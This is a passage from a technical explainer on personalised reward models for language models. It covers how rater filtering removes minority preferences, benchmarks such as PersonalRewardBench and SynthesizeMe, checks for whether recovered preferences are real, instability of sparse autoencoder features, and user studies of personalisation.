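Many defences against bad labels discount unusual choices, which people with unusual preferences often make. Suppose 80% of raters prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer concise ones, and everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time. Raters in the majority then agree with the majority verdict in 90% of comparisons, raters in the minority in 10%, and raters who click at random in 50%. A rule that removes everyone below 60% agreement therefore removes the minority along with the random clickers, and rates the minority as less reliable than the random clickers.

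Filtering raises the share of the two groups' choices that favour the detailed answer from 74% to 90%. With a KL weight of 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the policy's share of concise answers falls from 26% to 10%. The reward model's accuracy on the remaining labels would rise, so the developer might mistake the loss of the minority for an improvement. A reliability model that allows annotator accuracy below 50% could do more damage by treating each minority vote for the concise answer as evidence for the detailed one.

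Repeated comparisons help to separate these groups. Raters in both the majority and the minority would give the same answer twice 82% of the time, and random clickers would do so 50% of the time. But a test with only a few repeated comparisons is unreliable. If a developer repeats five comparisons and keeps everyone who matches at least four of their earlier answers, the developer would keep about 19% of the random clickers and drop about 22% of the genuine raters. Repetition also can't distinguish an honest minority from people who misread the instructions or lie, because all of them can answer consistently.

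Methods that recover hidden preferences still have to choose how much disagreement to treat as noise. A strong penalty on personal deviations removes rare tastes along with the noise, while a weak one leaves noise in the learned preferences. Cautious ranking by low quantiles can also work against a minority, as the Pell Grant example showed.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average utility on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor, which in effect gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this on the fitted preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment raters. Pooled RLHF, the random-rater rule and maximising the average without a floor each left some raters worse off than a random choice between the two responses would have. The floor prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average utility, and a small number of raters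 accounted for that reduction.

Those few raters may have unusual needs, or careless clicks may have produced strange estimates for them. Carelessness is a concern in this dataset because, in the reward-basis study described earlier, the reward fitted to a Community Alignment rater predicted that rater's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else. Before accepting lower average utility to protect these raters, a developer could ask them to repeat some comparisons and explain their answers.

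## Checking that the recovered preferences are real

A personalised reward model can score well without having learned anything about individual people. It may have had more training data than the model it beats, or exploited a formatting error, as happened with LoRe's released code. Six tests can rule out most such explanations.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Compare with an aggregate reward model of the same size, trained on the same data | Knowing the rater doesn't improve the predictions |
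| Hold out whole raters as well as individual comparisons | The model has memorised its training raters and can't serve new ones |
| Shuffle the rater IDs and retrain | Any gain that remains comes from something other than personal preferences |
| Retrain with different random seeds | The predictions may be sound, but the named dimensions are partly accidental |
| Change one dimension of a response and ask raters to choose again | The dimension only accompanies what raters care about |
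| Let users judge the trained policy's responses without knowing which model wrote them | The policy ignores the preferences, or users don't want it to apply them this way |

The last two tests need new judgements from people. The others need only existing data, so it makes sense to run them first.

### Comparing with an ordinary reward model

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared several personalised methods on real people's choices. Their own method, SynthesizeMe, writes a short persona for each user. It must infer why the user made each choice, often from only 5 to 15 comparisons.

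SynthesizeMe has a language model read two responses, guess which one the user chose and explain its guess. If the guess is wrong, the explanation is discarded. SynthesizeMe does this with ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user. If Ana chose the long answer about Paris, the explanation might be that she likes history or a friendly tone, and her other choices help decide which.

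The language model then writes a persona based on the surviving explanations and uses it to select the most informative of the user's past choices as examples. A developer can give the persona and examples to a language model that acts as a judge, or add them to a reward model's input.

The benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 723 PRISM participants. Ryan and colleagues kept only prompts that seemed suited to personalisation, comparisons on which five AI judges strongly disagreed, and users with at least five comparisons. They reserved half of the users for testing. For each test user, they gave each method some of the user's choices and measured how accurately it predicted others. The table shows accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a small network to predict choices from a few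 examples.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no information about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| AI judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 62.7% |

SynthesizeMe clearly helped the AI judge. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which had no information about the user, beat the judge and all three existing personalised methods. Adding SynthesizeMe to that reward model raised accuracy slightly on one dataset and lowered it on the other, and both changes were within the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly for AI judges.

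The ordinary model had an advantage because it trained on the full, unfiltered datasets. VPL might have done better with the same amount of data. However, developers face the same trade-off in practice, since an ordinary model can also learn from people who have made only one or two choices. Kang cites another 2025 study, by Rezk and colleagues, in which ordinary models often matched or beat personalised ones.

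VPL did better on a newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark started from questions that came with each user's criteria for a good answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and one that avoided them. VPL picked the response that met the criteria 67% of the time in each of two subject areas, compared with 58% and 61% for a fine-tuned Bradley-Terry model. The two models were about equal in the third area.

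But InternLM2-7B, an existing reward model that received no information about the user, beat VPL in all three areas, scoring 66% to 75%. One reason may be that the rejected responses were also somewhat worse overall. Human annotators scored them 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so a model could often pick the right response without knowing the user. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it can't test whether a method learns from someone's repeated choices.

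### Why simulated raters flatter these methods

On simulated raters, VPL beat an ordinary reward model by about 25 percentage points. Simulated raters make the task easier. They usually belong to a few types, so each type has plenty of data. They follow the same rule every time, so a perfect model could predict all their choices. The researchers also know which preferences they planted and can choose comparisons that reveal them. In the VPL test, the two types disagreed on every comparison, so an ordinary model could predict only about 50% of choices, while a perfect personalised one could predict 100%.

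Suppose instead that real raters form two equal groups that disagree on 20% of comparisons, and that everyone follows their own preference 80% of the time. The best ordinary model would predict 74% of choices correctly and the best personalised model 80%, so the largest possible gain falls from 50 percentage points to 6.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on three datasets and found that the gains depended heavily on the data.

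| Dataset | Raters | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% opposed the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, whose designers gave users opposite preferences for expertise, level of information and style. When users strongly disagreed, the methods' results differed by up to 36%. On TL;DR's summaries, the only dataset with real raters, nearly all the methods, including the ordinary reward model, did about equally well.

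Dong and colleagues attribute the TL;DR result to low disagreement among raters. That can't be the whole explanation, because TL;DR had a larger share of highly divided pairs than Personal-LLM. Some of the disagreement in TL;DR may also have been noise, which the researchers couldn't measure without repeated labels.

### How to read a small gain

A gain of one or two points may matter more than it seems, because no model can predict every choice of an inconsistent person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this inconsistency in a study where people chose between chatbot responses to questions they had previously asked. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had initially called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

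This doesn't mean that the accuracy ceiling is 68%. If people choose their preferred response 80% of the time on every comparison, they repeat their choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and a perfect model would predict 80% of their choices. But people could also have firm preferences on 36% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest. They would again repeat 68% of their choices, but a perfect model would predict only 68%. In general, for a repeat rate R, the ceiling lies between

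R and ½ × (1 + √(2R − 1))

This study's estimate is rough because it had so few participants. Its rating scale also allowed ties, so some participants may have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice.

Dong and colleagues call the gap between the ceiling and an ordinary model's accuracy the "room for personalization". If the ceiling is 75% and the ordinary model reaches 65%, a gain of 2 points is a fifth of that room. But a better ordinary model might close part of the gap by learning more about what everyone likes.

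An average can also hide a large gain for a few people. If 5% of raters gain 20 points and nobody else gains anything, the average rises by only 1 point. In Personal-LLM, one of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority on just 33% of comparisons. The ordinary reward model worked poorly for this user. Using a separate reward model for each user solved the problem. The method with the best average accuracy, which combined shared training with a learned vector for each user, only partly solved it.

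Results for individual raters are noisy. With 20 test comparisons, the measured accuracy for one rater has a standard error of about 11 points, so accuracy will seem to improve a lot for some raters by chance. A developer can use half of the test comparisons to find the raters for whom accuracy seems to improve most, then check whether it still improves for them on the other half.

### Shuffled IDs and borrowed histories

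Suppose a personalised model beats the ordinary one by 3 points. The developer reassigns the training and test comparisons to raters at random, retrains the model and still finds a gain of 2 points. At most about 1 point of the original gain can come from knowing which rater made each comparison. The rest might come from the model's extra parameters or from a data leak.

It is cheaper to keep the trained model and give it someone else's history, but this can exaggerate how much the model knows about people. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that a random person's history usually covers different subjects too. The paper compared several replacements for a user's own history:

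| What the model received instead of the user's own history | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| A random user's history | 10.1 |
| No history, with a model trained to use one | About 5 |
| A similar user's history | 3.5 |
| No history, with a model trained without any | 2.2 |
| Closely related items from other users | 1.1 |

Using the user's history improved performance by only 2.2 points over a model that never used histories, and related items from other people provided half of that gain. Swapping in a random history lowered performance by 10.1 points, but this mostly reflects the harm done by an irrelevant history. According to the paper, even the harder comparisons don't isolate the effect of a user's identity.

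Ryan and colleagues ran a similar check on their personas. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched that statement. Personas from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched the right person's statement 56% of the time and a random person's statement about 46% of the time. The personas therefore contained some personal information, but most matches came from descriptions that would fit many people.

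### Whether the same dimensions return

A model can predict choices well and still learn different dimensions each time it is trained. Rotation ambiguity causes this in reward bases, and sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values between training runs. They paired each feature with its best match in the other run and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7.

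Separate training runs shared only 42% of their features on Pythia, a small language model, and 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had accurate descriptions, so a clear description is not evidence that a feature will appear in another run.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead, comparing autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of a language model's activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, even the autoencoders trained on less data preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. But with one common design, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50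 million. With another design, the figures were 28% and 47%.

Even features paired by the matching procedure could have different meanings. One responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. The study shows that similar overall performance doesn't guarantee the same features, but not how much of the mismatch a change of seed alone would cause.

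Some of this instability may do little harm. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that each unstable feature contributes little to predictions. Like rotated reward functions, groups of these features also tend to span the same few directions in every run, even when the individual features differ.

These autoencoders had thousands of features, while WIMHF normally uses 32. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders share more features across training runs, so WIMHF's features may be more stable, but a developer should still check. One way is to train WIMHF five times, measure every run's features on the same comparisons, and name only the features that have a close match in most runs. If the predictions are stable but the features aren't, the developer can still use the predictions but shouldn't build a slider from a single feature.

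### Changing one dimension at a time

To test whether raters care about a dimension, a developer can write two versions of a response that differ only in that dimension. For example, one version might use paragraphs and the other a bulleted list, with the same content and length. Raters whose recovered preferences favor paragraphs should choose them more often than other raters do. About 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true 60% to 40% preference, so this test is more practical for a group than for one person.

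If the edit changes the feature's value but not the raters' choices, the feature was probably a proxy for something else. Sustainability in the Community Alignment data may be an example, since the responses that mentioned it were often off-topic. Raters can also respond to the edit even though the feature's value doesn't change.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each sparse autoencoder feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features with accurate descriptions, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. People who reviewed a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate their feature rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

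A "refusal" feature with this fault would miss many refusals, so a developer who used it to find and reverse harmful labels would leave some of those labels in the data.

### Asking users about the policy's responses

As in the simulated kitchen, high accuracy on existing comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their accuracy on Personalized RewardBench and by the quality of the policies they produced. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the models were ranked by accuracy on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench instead, the correlation with policy quality was 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of policy quality, and it did better on measures that emphasise the top-ranked models. With only six models, however, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to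 chance. The policy scores also came from an AI judge, not from the users themselves.

Gains on simulated users sometimes carry over to people. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method that picks a response for a user based on their answers to a few questions. In a blind test with 960 people, the method kept the advantage it had shown in simulation. But it chose from only 20 written responses or 40 images, which is much easier than writing a new response for each user. *PRISM-X* (2026), which tested personalised fine-tuning with both real and simulated users, concludes that simulated users can't yet replace real ones.

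Users may also dislike personalisation that is based on accurate information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of responses to their own questions. One response in each pair was ordinary, and the other drew on a profile of the person's preferences and recent experiences. They preferred the personalised response 39% of the time and the ordinary one 42% of the time, and otherwise rated the two about the same. When the researchers told the model to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. AI judges chose the personalised responses much more often than the users did.

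The results also depended on which model wrote the responses. Under the standard instructions, users preferred personalised responses from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but ordinary ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study put personal information in the prompt instead of training a policy on users' choices, and it selected questions where that information substantially changed the response. It therefore doesn't show how often users would notice or mind personalisation in everyday use.

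Overall results can hide opposite errors for different groups. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two equal groups, one of which wants answer A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that reverses these rates still gives answer A half of the time overall, which matches the population, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

A personalised model also needs its own safety tests. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, then fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. Its scores on both fell by up to 20% on the two simulated datasets, where personalisation had improved predictions most, and barely changed on TL;DR. They compared the results with the original model, so some of the loss may come from further training on narrow data rather than from personalisation. Fine-tuning the same model on an equal amount of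 data pooled across users would help separate the two.
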